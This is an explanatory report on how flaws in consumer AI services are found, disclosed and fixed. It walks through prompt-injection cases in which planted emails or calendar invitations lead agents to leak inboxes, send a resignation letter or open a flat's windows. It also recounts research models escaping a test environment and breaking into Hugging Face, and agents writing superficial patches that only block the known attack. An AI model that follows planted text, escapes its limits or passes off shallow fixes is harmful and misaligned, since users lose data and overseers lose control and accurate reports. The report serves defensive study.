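# Vulnerability disclosure and outside participation in securing consumer AI services

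## Flaws in consumer AI services and how they are reported

A consumer AI service is an AI product that a company offers to the general public and usually runs on its own servers. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is the best known. Others include browsers that carry out tasks for their user, companion apps, and toys that hold a conversation. Because one company stores many people's conversations, a single flaw (any defect that can cause harm) may expose all of them. The first to find a flaw may be the company's own staff or an outside researcher, someone who tests the service but is neither employed by the company nor under contract to it. Vulnerability disclosure covers what the finder reports, to whom, and when.

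Where there are no legal requirements, companies set, apply and check their own security practices, which is called self-regulation. How far this can work depends on what goes wrong, which varies a good deal between parts of a service.

### The layers of a service

The model at the centre of these services is a trained system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example of a flaw at this level. Atlas is OpenAI's browser, and its agent mode reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In a demonstration, OpenAI's testing tool put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter, even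 though every program involved ran as its programmers had written it.

Consumer AI services also include application code around the model, such as the website and the phone and desktop apps. ChatGPT can preview a working web page inside the chat, running it in a sandbox, an isolated frame that keeps the page away from the app's data and stops it contacting outside servers without consent. The security company Check Point found that a page could escape this sandbox. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open pop-up windows, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed them, and a second frame nested inside the page had an unmodified copy of the pop-up function. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), this defeated Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that OpenAI had introduced in June 2026 to stop data leaking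 out of conversations.

The next layer is the accounts and tools that a user connects. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) recounts ShadowLeak, an attack that the security firm Radware demonstrated in September 2025. Radware hid instructions in an email. When ChatGPT's research agent, which had access to the user's Gmail, read the email, it collected sensitive information from the inbox and sent it to a server the attacker controlled.

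Companies also build on third-party components, much of it free software that volunteers or other firms maintain. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes a 2023 bug in redis-py, a library its servers used to fetch stored user information quickly. The library reused a pool of connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and went to whoever used it next. This usually produced an error, but sometimes the leftover data had the expected form, and some users saw other users' chat titles. The bug may also have shown strangers the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

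The last type of flaw is in hosting, the computers and storage on which everything runs. 302.ai is an aggregator, which gives customers access to many companies' chatbots through one account. It had left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to the public, so anyone could read the files there without tricking a model or breaking any code. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the area held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses.

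Real attacks often combine several layers of a service. In September 2026 Check Point demonstrated one that used the model, the Gmail connection and the hosting. A planted instruction could make a victim's ChatGPT session fetch data from the victim's Gmail and pass it to another ChatGPT account. OpenAI meant to keep the two sessions' environments separate, but both sessions could read and write notes in the same internal service, and the data passed through those notes.

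### Four kinds of flaw

An ordinary software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a security property, such as the privacy of another user's data. The pop-up escape and the open storage area are both of this kind, and they harm users who did nothing unusual. A change to the code or the settings can remove such a flaw altogether. The standard example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to send the command and the user's input separately, so the database can never treat input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C notes that the attack is now rare on websites, though only after a decade of breaches.

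Prompt injection is an attack that plants text in material an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction. The resignation email was an example. The victim is the user whose assistant reads the text, and the attacker needs no access to the user's account. David C argues that the comparison to SQL injection is misleading because a database handles commands and data differently, while a language model does not. The model uses everything in a prompt to predict what comes next, so programmers have no boundary to enforce. Training a model to favour its owner's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Filters that block known phrases do little because attackers can keep rewording them.

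He advises assuming that the model will sometimes follow planted text, and limiting the damage with ordinary code. While processing a stranger's email, for instance, an assistant should have no more privileges than the stranger has. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to claim otherwise, also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expects constant testing and retraining to make attacks harder and more expensive. A code change can remove a particular route by which stolen data leaves. OpenAI closed Check Point's channel between accounts by shutting down the internal service that carried it, but the model could still follow planted text.

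A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it break its own content rules. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, but in a jailbreak the user manipulates the model, so any victim is usually someone else whom the user targets with the output. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* treats the two as distinct techniques, though attackers can use one to help the other, and calls the contest over jailbreaks an arms race. Developers block the prompts they know about, and hobbyists find new ones and share them online. Companies and researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks belong in security reports.

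A chatbot can produce harmful output without an attacker. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape* (2026), asked chatbots on the companion service Character.ai whether they were human. One replied "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, also insisted that it was. A bot on a rival service, Nastia, answered that it was "not quite human". These few exchanges do not show how common false answers are, and the bots were playing parts, but a user who believes such an answer is still at risk. No line of code contains the false answer, so a programmer cannot delete it. A company can retrain the model, change its standing instructions or put a fixed reply in front of it, but each of these will miss some wordings, for much the same reason that phrase filters miss injections.

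### Silence, coordinated disclosure, publication

Whoever finds a flaw can keep quiet about it to avoid alerting attackers, but others may find it independently. In March 2026 Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described how one malicious prompt could send a conversation's contents out of ChatGPT unnoticed through DNS requests, the lookups that turn a site's name into an address. According to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem and had finished the fix on 20 February. If so, two parties found the same weakness separately, and a malicious third party could have done the same. Even if a company repairs a flaw on its own servers, silence leaves users unable to judge whether their data got out.

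Coordinated disclosure means telling the company first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. In the pop-up case, for example, OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the permissions involved, and the details appeared in the press on 5 November, when they were of no use to an attacker. The practice leaves users exposed and uninformed while the company works, at a speed they cannot influence. Cybernews found the 302.ai files on 2 August, told the company on 11 August and found them closed on 8 September. Anyone could have copied them for up to four weeks after the warning. The company never replied, yet TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* called its response prompt, which suggests that expectations are loose.

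Immediate publication lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on the company, but it also gives attackers the same information on the same day. In the nearest recent example, Sammy Azdoufal, an independent researcher, bought a small talking robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. He found that some of its cloud systems had no login checks, so strangers could read conversations or rewrite the instructions that governed a robot's personality. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* reports that he first tried to alert the maker, and that the news site The Verge tried ten company email addresses without a substantive answer. He published in October 2026 with the flaws still open. One received a CVE identifier, a public catalogue number for a known vulnerability, and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The number of exposed conversations is uncertain. Cybernews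 gives 8.3 million, while TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026), relaying The Verge, gives 13 million.

After publication, owners knew to stop confiding in the robot and to consider switching off its cloud chats. They could not fix the flaws, and an attacker who read the advisory could still exploit them. But a finder whose messages go unanswered has nobody to coordinate with, and the only alternative was to let owners keep talking to the robot without a warning.

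### What hosting changes

The robot's owners could do nothing because, as Azdoufal put it, "The brain isn't in the robot." Like most consumer AI, it runs on the company's servers. This helps users when the company does act. In October 2026 OpenAI repaired a flaw that let an attacker read someone's private chats once that person opened a shared link. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* notes that users had nothing to install because the repair was on the servers.

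Software on a user's own machine takes longer to fix than a web service. On 31 March 2026 attackers slipped malicious code into Axios, a widely used programming library, and an automated process that OpenAI used for its Mac apps downloaded it. That process had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) reports no evidence that the certificate was stolen. The company still replaced it and told every Mac user to update by 8 May, though the web version did not need an update. A second attack of the same type soon followed, and OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* set Mac users a new deadline of 12 June.

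The drawback of hosting is that outsiders cannot inspect the software. A researcher can take apart a program on her own computer and compare versions to see what the company changed. With a hosted service, she can only repeat her attack. According to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026), Check Point did this after the pop-up fix and confirmed that its method no longer worked. Such a test is good evidence that one method is blocked, but weak evidence about similar ones. A month after that fix, another firm, Parameter Labs, reported the shared-link flaw, which used the same preview feature. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two were separate vulnerabilities.

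Outsiders are even less able to learn whether anyone was harmed. After the 2023 leak, OpenAI could search its own logs and notify the people affected. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that Parameter Labs said it had found no evidence that anyone had used the shared-link flaw against real users, but it had tested only on accounts it controlled, so it could hardly have found any. In the 302.ai case, TechRadar listed unknowns, including how long the files had been open and who else had found them, and thought answers highly unlikely.

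### Four tests

Whether companies can secure these services by themselves depends on four narrower questions.

1. Do companies alone find the serious flaws? The serious ones are those that expose other people's data or let a stranger act through their accounts. A company may well have found a flaw before an outsider reported it, as OpenAI said of the DNS route, but the evidence for that usually sits in the company's own records.
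2. Do they fix them promptly and fully? For an ordinary vulnerability, this means counting the days from report to repair and then trying close variants of the attack. Nobody can hold prompt injection to that standard, so the fair measure there is how little an assistant can do once it has followed planted text.
3. Do all companies do so, or only the largest? OpenAI answered Check Point and repaired the flaws. 302.ai's owner closed its storage without a word, and Energize Lab had not publicly addressed Azdoufal's findings when he published. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern.
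4. Can anyone else check? A company's statement that it has fixed a flaw, or that nobody abused it, is worth more if someone with no stake in the answer can test it. That takes access to the service, and for the question of abuse it takes access to the logs.

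## What companies do on their own

A company that runs a chatbot knows things about it that no outsider can, because it has the source code, server settings and logs. When it finds a flaw itself, it can start the repair immediately, and no outsider holds the details in the meantime.

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that AI has given defenders two new advantages over attackers. Defenders can let AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, read their code directly. They can also use the newest models, while attackers depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI calls this head start the defender's window and expects it to shrink as open-weight models improve.

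Companies also have a commercial reason to secure their services, since customers may leave one that leaks their conversations. The case for self-regulation is that the people who can see the system best and have the best tools are already working to secure it, and outside reports will mostly repeat what they know.

### Searching their own systems

Security teams have long attacked their own products to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. The OpenAI tool that planted the resignation email in Atlas automates this practice. SecurityWeek lists continuous red teaming and grants for outside projects among OpenAI's security measures in 2025. In *Security on the path to AGI*, published in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was already using its own AI to detect attacks.

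AI has since taken over much of the routine security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems at OpenAI sort almost all initial security alerts before human analysts see them, and Codex, the company's programming agent, checks code changes for vulnerabilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that ChatGPT Work found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour dealing with them. A company can repeat such a quick search every day, although a personal website is a small target.

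OpenAI runs a continuous process for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which it calls a Defense Factory. AI agents first list the company's services, noting which ones face the internet and which team owns each. Other agents then read the source code for weaknesses and combine their findings with existing vulnerability reports. To test a suspected flaw, an agent tries to exploit it in an isolated copy of the service. If the attack works, agents assign the problem to a team, write a fix and test it against the running copy. People review the consequential changes and check the fixes after deployment.

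The process grew out of a security sprint in which, according to OpenAI, more than 250 people worked through over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. That is an impressive rate of repair, but it also means that OpenAI's systems had 53 such issues that morning. Some may have been new discoveries. Others probably came from the backlog of existing findings that OpenAI was gathering at the time, which would mean the company knew about them and had not yet fixed them. OpenAI does not say how many were new, or whether any of the 53 exposed users' data.

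Its other figures are percentages without totals. Agents marked 37% of the findings as duplicates. They reproduced 19.5% of findings by running the attack, and the false-positive rate after that step was 0.81%, so a flaw the system confirms is almost always real. The remaining four-fifths are harder to interpret, because a finding can fail to reproduce when it is wrong or when the test copy lacks a component the attack needs. OpenAI worked on telling these cases apart but does not publish how many there were of each. None of the figures measure what the search missed.

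OpenAI also reports finding that some fixes in its code repository had not yet reached all of its servers. An outside researcher who repeated the attack on a server without the fix would have found that it still worked.

The Defense Factory is also best suited to ordinary vulnerabilities, which an agent can reproduce and then remove by changing the code. It helps much less with prompt injection or a chatbot's false answers, where a company can mostly just limit the damage. One way to do this, described in Brockman's *The Defender's Window*, is to design systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe.

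OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes a July 2026 incident in which the company's research models escaped the limits of a test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The models used exposed credentials and several vulnerabilities in sequence. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the technical report it published in August. This was a research environment rather than a consumer service, but the victim went public first even though OpenAI had the logs and the best view of its own agents.

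### Hired help

Companies also bring in outside specialists. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral Systems would join its next sprint. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* reports that they will work alongside OpenAI's teams, use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses, and assess the fixes. It also reports that, for the previous sprint, OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its product engineers to finding and fixing vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* describes a smaller commitment, with a quarter of OpenAI's developers setting aside some time.

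Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI for setting an example, as partners tend to do. A hired firm brings a fresh perspective and can see code that outside researchers cannot. But it can examine only what the client allows, and in ordinary security contracts the client decides what becomes public. OpenAI seems to think that staff and contractors are not enough, since it raised its rewards for outside reports in the same announcement.

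Other companies get similar tools from AI developers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations its Mythos Preview model for defensive work, and OpenAI has a rival model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported in April that most companies with access to either model were using it to find exploitable flaws in their own internal systems.

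People disagree about how much better these models are than what attackers have. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester and bug hunter, examines the sceptics' main points. Mythos found only one low-severity bug in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, and the firm AISLE Security reported that cheaper models could identify the same bugs as Mythos. But the makers of the Firefox browser and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite of cURL's experience, and the review concludes that the data cannot yet settle the question. If AISLE is right, defenders have a shorter head start than OpenAI suggests, because attackers could find much the same bugs with a cheap model.

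Some of this work takes place in public. Consumer AI services depend on free software, as the redis-py leak showed, and in June 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits started a programme with OpenAI to search such software for bugs using AI. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) lists cURL, Python and aiohttp among the first 19 projects, and counts 37 patches that the projects had already accepted. By August the firm had counted 2,036 potential bugs across 70 projects and confirmed 1,357 of them. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466, about a third of the confirmed bugs, and another 213 fixes were waiting. Anthropic similarly wrote of Glasswing in May that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch what the models find.

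Trail of Bits' tally is more useful as evidence than anything OpenAI has published about its own systems, because it gives the project and severity of each listed bug and links to the fix, so a sceptic can read the code. No comparable record exists for a hosted service. OpenAI promises a public page of confirmed vulnerabilities that have a CVE identifier, with links to its advisories, but a flaw that staff find and fix on the company's own servers may never get an identifier. Flaws found in-house rarely become public, so the published record consists mostly of outsiders' findings and can't support a fair comparison between the two. The record would look much the same whether a company caught nineteen in twenty of its serious flaws itself or only five in twenty.

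### Do the patches work?

Repairs are the part of in-house work that outsiders can test. AI could make them much faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, found that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix one in 2021, whereas an agent can write a patch in minutes.

The usual check on a patch is to rerun the proof of concept, the input that demonstrated the flaw. If the program no longer crashes, the patch passes. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this test is too easy, using a flaw in mruby, a program that runs Ruby code. When a Ruby command has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the compiler, it sometimes did not, and the part of mruby that runs the code then read memory it should not have accessed. The human developers corrected the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check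 where the crash occurred, which stopped the crash. But a closely related command still caused the same illegal read, and some harmless programs now gave wrong answers without reporting an error.

Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland built a test that this sort of patch would fail. They took 213 past vulnerabilities from 32 C and C++ projects, all with the fault somewhere other than where the program crashes. They moved each into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, because on an older benchmark about a quarter of the agents' patches had been near copies of the developers' published fixes. Then they generated many variants of each attack, along with harmless inputs. An agent solved a task only if its patch stopped every variant, passed the project's own tests, and gave the same output on harmless inputs as a carefully checked reference fix.

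They ran 11 agents. Results for five of them, in percent of tasks:

| Agent | Stops the original attack | Stops all variants | Keeps normal behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |

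On average, the easy check made agents look 1.83 times as successful as they were. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved, and a budget up to five times larger barely helped. The tasks are deliberately hard cases in older programming languages, so Codex probably repairs ordinary flaws in a chatbot's website more often than the 59.2% measured here. The gap between the first and last columns is more worrying, because it shows how much a company can overestimate its agents' success.

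For a second test, Off-by-1 Labs, the research unit of the password-manager company 1Password, chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities whose fixes needed changes in several places. Two were in AI products: Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and Spring AI, a toolkit for adding language models to Java programs. The others were in Linux, Chrome, the mail server Exim and the messaging software ActiveMQ. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), the researchers wanted flaws too new for the models to have seen in training.

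The researchers gave each flaw to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 20 attempts at each combination of nine prompt versions and three software environments. This produced 540 patches per model per flaw, or 6,480 in all. They excluded 400 attempts in which the model had apparently looked up the real fix. Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something unrelated, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

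Some prompts deliberately included wrong information, to imitate a developer who has misdiagnosed the problem. Clean fixes fell to 15% in those cases, and rose only to 31% when the information was correct. In the Spring AI flaw, user input could reach a component that executes expressions, and the safe repair was to replace that component with a restricted version. Both models often wrote a weaker patch that filtered certain characters out of the input, which blocks the known attack but leaves the dangerous component in place and may still allow other attacks.

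flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile but detailed critique of the study, points out that the two models under test also graded the patches, and that their grades matched the researchers' own judgement only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the official fix used as the answer key contained a mistake, which the Linux developers corrected one change later. By flyingpenguin's account, 248 patches reproduced the mistake and the graders caught only 24, which makes the patches look better than they were. The study also has no human baseline, and the Linux example suggests that one would matter, since the first human fix was defective too.

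In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) objects that the FLAWED researchers ignored most earlier research and described comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review". She also notes that Trail of Bits, which published its own criticism of the study, was OpenAI's partner and the researchers' previous employer. 1Password also has a commercial interest, because it sells security products. It has since accepted that the default settings and cost limits it chose may have reduced the models' performance.

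The 26% figure is imprecise, but it is consistent with the finding in *PatchBench*, a much better test, that agents are good at stopping the attack they are given and far less good at removing the underlying flaw. This matters for the Defense Factory, where agents wrote every patch. OpenAI reports rolling back only 0.53% of fixes, but engineers usually roll back a change when something visibly breaks, which a shallow patch would not cause. OpenAI's process has safeguards that the benchmarks lacked, including human review, and it tests normal behaviour as well as the security fix. But if the retest after deployment only repeats the original attack, it is the same check that the best agents in *PatchBench* passed 97% of the time, and OpenAI does not say whether it also tries variants. In its response to the 1Password study, Anthropic advised verifying patches by running the code rather than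 inspecting it, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

### How much security a company will pay for

A company that could find and fix a flaw may still decide that the search costs too much. A simple model illustrates why. Let p0 be the chance of a serious breach if the company spends nothing on security, and let x be its security spending in millions of dollars. Each extra million removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so the chance falls to p0·e^(−kx), where k measures how much protection a million buys. A breach causes L million dollars of total harm. The company bears only a share s of this, through lost customers, fines and repair costs, and the users whose conversations leak bear the rest.

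The company wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss:

x + s·L·p0·e^(−kx)

It should keep spending for as long as another dollar cuts its expected loss by more than a dollar. That stops at

x = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·s·L)

and if k·p0·s·L is 1 or less, the company spends nothing. Putting this x back into the formula for the chance of a breach gives a remaining risk of 1/(k·s·L).

With invented numbers, suppose k = 1 per million dollars, p0 = 0.5 and L = $40 million:

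| Share of the harm the company bears | Spending | Remaining chance of a breach | Spending plus expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3.0M | 2.5% | $4.0M |
| 50% | $2.3M | 5% | $4.3M |
| 25% | $1.6M | 10% | $5.6M |
| 5% | $0 | 50% | $20.0M |

The company that bears a quarter of the harm saves about $1.4 million and leaves its users with four times the risk. This can happen even if its staff are careful and honest, because their calculation is correct for the costs the company itself bears.

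Better AI tools lower the remaining risk but don't close the gap between companies that bear different shares of the harm. If the tools double k, so that each million buys twice the protection, the remaining risk halves wherever s is high enough for the company to spend anything. The risk is then 5% for the company bearing a quarter of the harm and 1.25% for the fully liable one, still a fourfold gap. If attackers get better tools too, p0 rises, and the company spends more until the remaining risk is back at the same level.

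Defenders of self-regulation reply that s is high in practice. A chatbot's reputation is worth a great deal to its maker, and business customers add pressure because they can write security terms into contracts and move large accounts elsewhere. Ordinary users also benefit when their conversations run on the same systems as those of business customers. This argument is strong for OpenAI, and the scale of its sprint is consistent with a belief that a breach would be very expensive. The argument is weaker for a toy maker with no business customers. A small company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its s is low for a big enough breach, whatever the law says.

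Another weakness of relying on reputation is that it suffers only when failures become known. Someone whose birth date turns up in a criminal's file usually cannot tell which service leaked it. A company that depends on its reputation has a strong reason to prevent breaches, but an equally strong reason to keep quiet about those that happen. In the model, outside discovery therefore matters even when outsiders find nothing new, because the prospect that they will find and publish a flaw raises s.

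### Promises without penalties

Companies have also promised governments that they will do more than their own interest requires. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, and to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses through bounties, contests or prizes, or by adding AI systems to their existing bounty programmes. In doing so, they acknowledged that in-house testing would miss things. The commitments carried no penalties, and those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. More companies signed later, bringing the total to 16.

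In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. The scores reflect what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and allow anyone who steals them to run it. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

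A zero on this rubric can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Security teams have decent reasons not to describe their defences in detail, so the weights score in particular may understate what companies do. The ambiguity is itself a problem for self-regulation, because two years after the promise, researchers tried to check whether companies had kept it and in many cases could not tell. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

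On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, under which companies mostly reported on themselves. Like those commitments, the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, so a company could dismiss its auditor or ignore the findings without breaking the law. No company whose main business is companion apps or talking toys signed it, and neither did 302.ai or Energize Lab.

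## What academics, independent researchers and civil society find

Outside researchers see a service roughly as its users do, without its source code or logs, and a company can close their accounts or threaten legal action. But they decide for themselves what to test, including products whose makers test very little, and they can publish results the company would rather keep quiet. A university team looking for a new kind of attack will report very different findings from a consumer group worried about a talking teddy bear.

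### Academics

Academics mostly test products that anyone can sign up for. Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Google's Gemini assistant for *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), using ordinary equipment and their own Google accounts.

The researchers' main attack on Gemini starts with a calendar invitation whose title contains planted instructions. Gemini reads the title only when the victim asks about upcoming meetings. Google had partly anticipated this. A central component called the orchestrator plans each task, and only it may start the specialised agents that handle the calendar, email or devices in the home. An agent that reads a poisoned invitation therefore cannot start the agent that controls the home. But it passes what it has read to the orchestrator, including the planted instructions to wait for an ordinary reply from the user and then act. In one demonstration, Gemini opened the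 windows of a flat after the user thanked it for reading out his events.

The paper rates 14 scenarios:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video of the user; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| High | Abusive messages; switching on the boiler; switching on lights; locating the user |
| Medium | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file to the phone |
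| Low | Disinformation |

The paper presents phishing and the worm as extensions of other attacks, and for disinformation it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration.

Each rating combines the harm an attack would do with how easy it is. The team measured ease by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. Most of the attacks needed only standard equipment (3), a computing graduate's skill (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a routine action by the victim (2). These scores average 2.5, and the paper calls any attack scoring 2.4 or more "very likely".

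Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although their own list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%. They scored their own attacks, and the usual likelihood score of 2.5 is close to the cut-off. If every attack lost a point, the usual score would fall to 2.33, which is only "likely", but all ten would still rate high or above on the paper's own matrix. The bigger problem is that the score measures how easy an attack is, not how many people would want to use a calendar invitation to open a stranger's windows. The researchers tested only on themselves, so they could not know whether anyone had tried.

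The team reported its findings through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025 and also alerted a few Google employees directly. Google asked for 90 days, which ran to late May, and on 26 June it sent a statement for the paper, which came out in August. By then Google had added confirmation prompts before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It said it had rerun the original attacks along with many variations, as the *PatchBench* researchers did.

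Google also wrote that it had accelerated mitigations "already in progress", so the report may have sped up Google's response more than it added to what Google knew. But in the same statement, Google credited the researchers with helping it spot a novel attack. It also called their scenarios "theoretical", although the team had filmed the attacks working on the live product.

The study also shows the limits of outside testing. Google had described five layers of defence for Gemini, and Nassi and colleagues write that these "were ineffective or weren't deployed" during their tests. Outside testers cannot tell a defence that fails from one that is missing. The team calculated that its recommended defences would cut the ease score to 7/6, or 1.17, just below the 1.2 upper limit for "unlikely", and would bring every risk down to medium or lower. The team does not report testing this estimate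 by attacking the repaired product.

Academics also find weaknesses relevant to every chatbot. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues report that a certain kind of repetitive request made ChatGPT stop behaving as an assistant, and that a small fraction of what it wrote next was copied directly from its training text. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the study, puts the rate of copying at 150 times that of ordinary use. This matters for privacy because text gathered from the web can include personal details.

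Only the company has the full training text, so outsiders struggle to confirm that a passage is a copy. But Nasr's team published its method, so others could try it on later models. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025), researchers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini resisted a disguised version of the method, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash still drifted off task. They did not try to extract any data.

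### Independent researchers

Independent researchers test AI services using the same access as customers, or through systems a company has left exposed on the internet. They find serious flaws in the largest services, including the ChatGPT account takeover flaw of October 2026. They may be the only people looking for flaws at small companies.

Two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, discovered that anyone with a Google account could log in to a web console containing children's conversations with Bondu's AI plush toy. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reports that about 50,000 chats were exposed, covering virtually every child who had used the toy. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports more than 50,000. The number of children is smaller, since both figures count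 chats. The console also showed names, birth dates and family details, according to HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids*.

HotHardware reports that Bondu shut the console quickly after the researchers told the company about it, but does not say how long that took. Thacker published his account on 29 January 2026, after the repair. Coordinated disclosure worked about as well as it can in this case, and the outcome was much better than at 302.ai or Energize Lab.

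Bondu said it had found no evidence of misuse by anyone other than the two researchers. The researchers could not check this without Bondu's login records. They also could not have confirmed the flaw without seeing children's private conversations, which helps explain why this kind of work is legally delicate.

The case also drew attention to the extent of employee access, which no attack would reveal. US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Bondu with questions about the exposed data. Her letter quotes an explanation that the whole team shared customer support work and so "they all had access". Closing the console to strangers would not by itself change how many employees could read children's conversations with their toys.

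Malwarebytes points out that Bondu's safety statement described 18 months of testing the toy's safety and behaviour but did not mention security or privacy. The company seems to have worried much more about what the toy would say to children than about who could read their replies.

### Public contests

Contests can try many more attacks than a single researcher, because they give hundreds or thousands of people the same targets and pay for results. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, ran the largest such contest of 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. From 8 March to 6 April, entrants tried to make AI agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records.

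The organisers hid the models' names so that entrants could not target a particular company. They also simulated the tools, so a successful attack harmed nobody. Automated judges scored the entries, and government experts heard appeals.

Gray Swan then held a narrower contest in late 2025, limited to prompt injection through outside material such as emails, web pages and code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. This time an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep its final reply to the user from revealing it. In one scenario, planted text told an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary of urgent messages.

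| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

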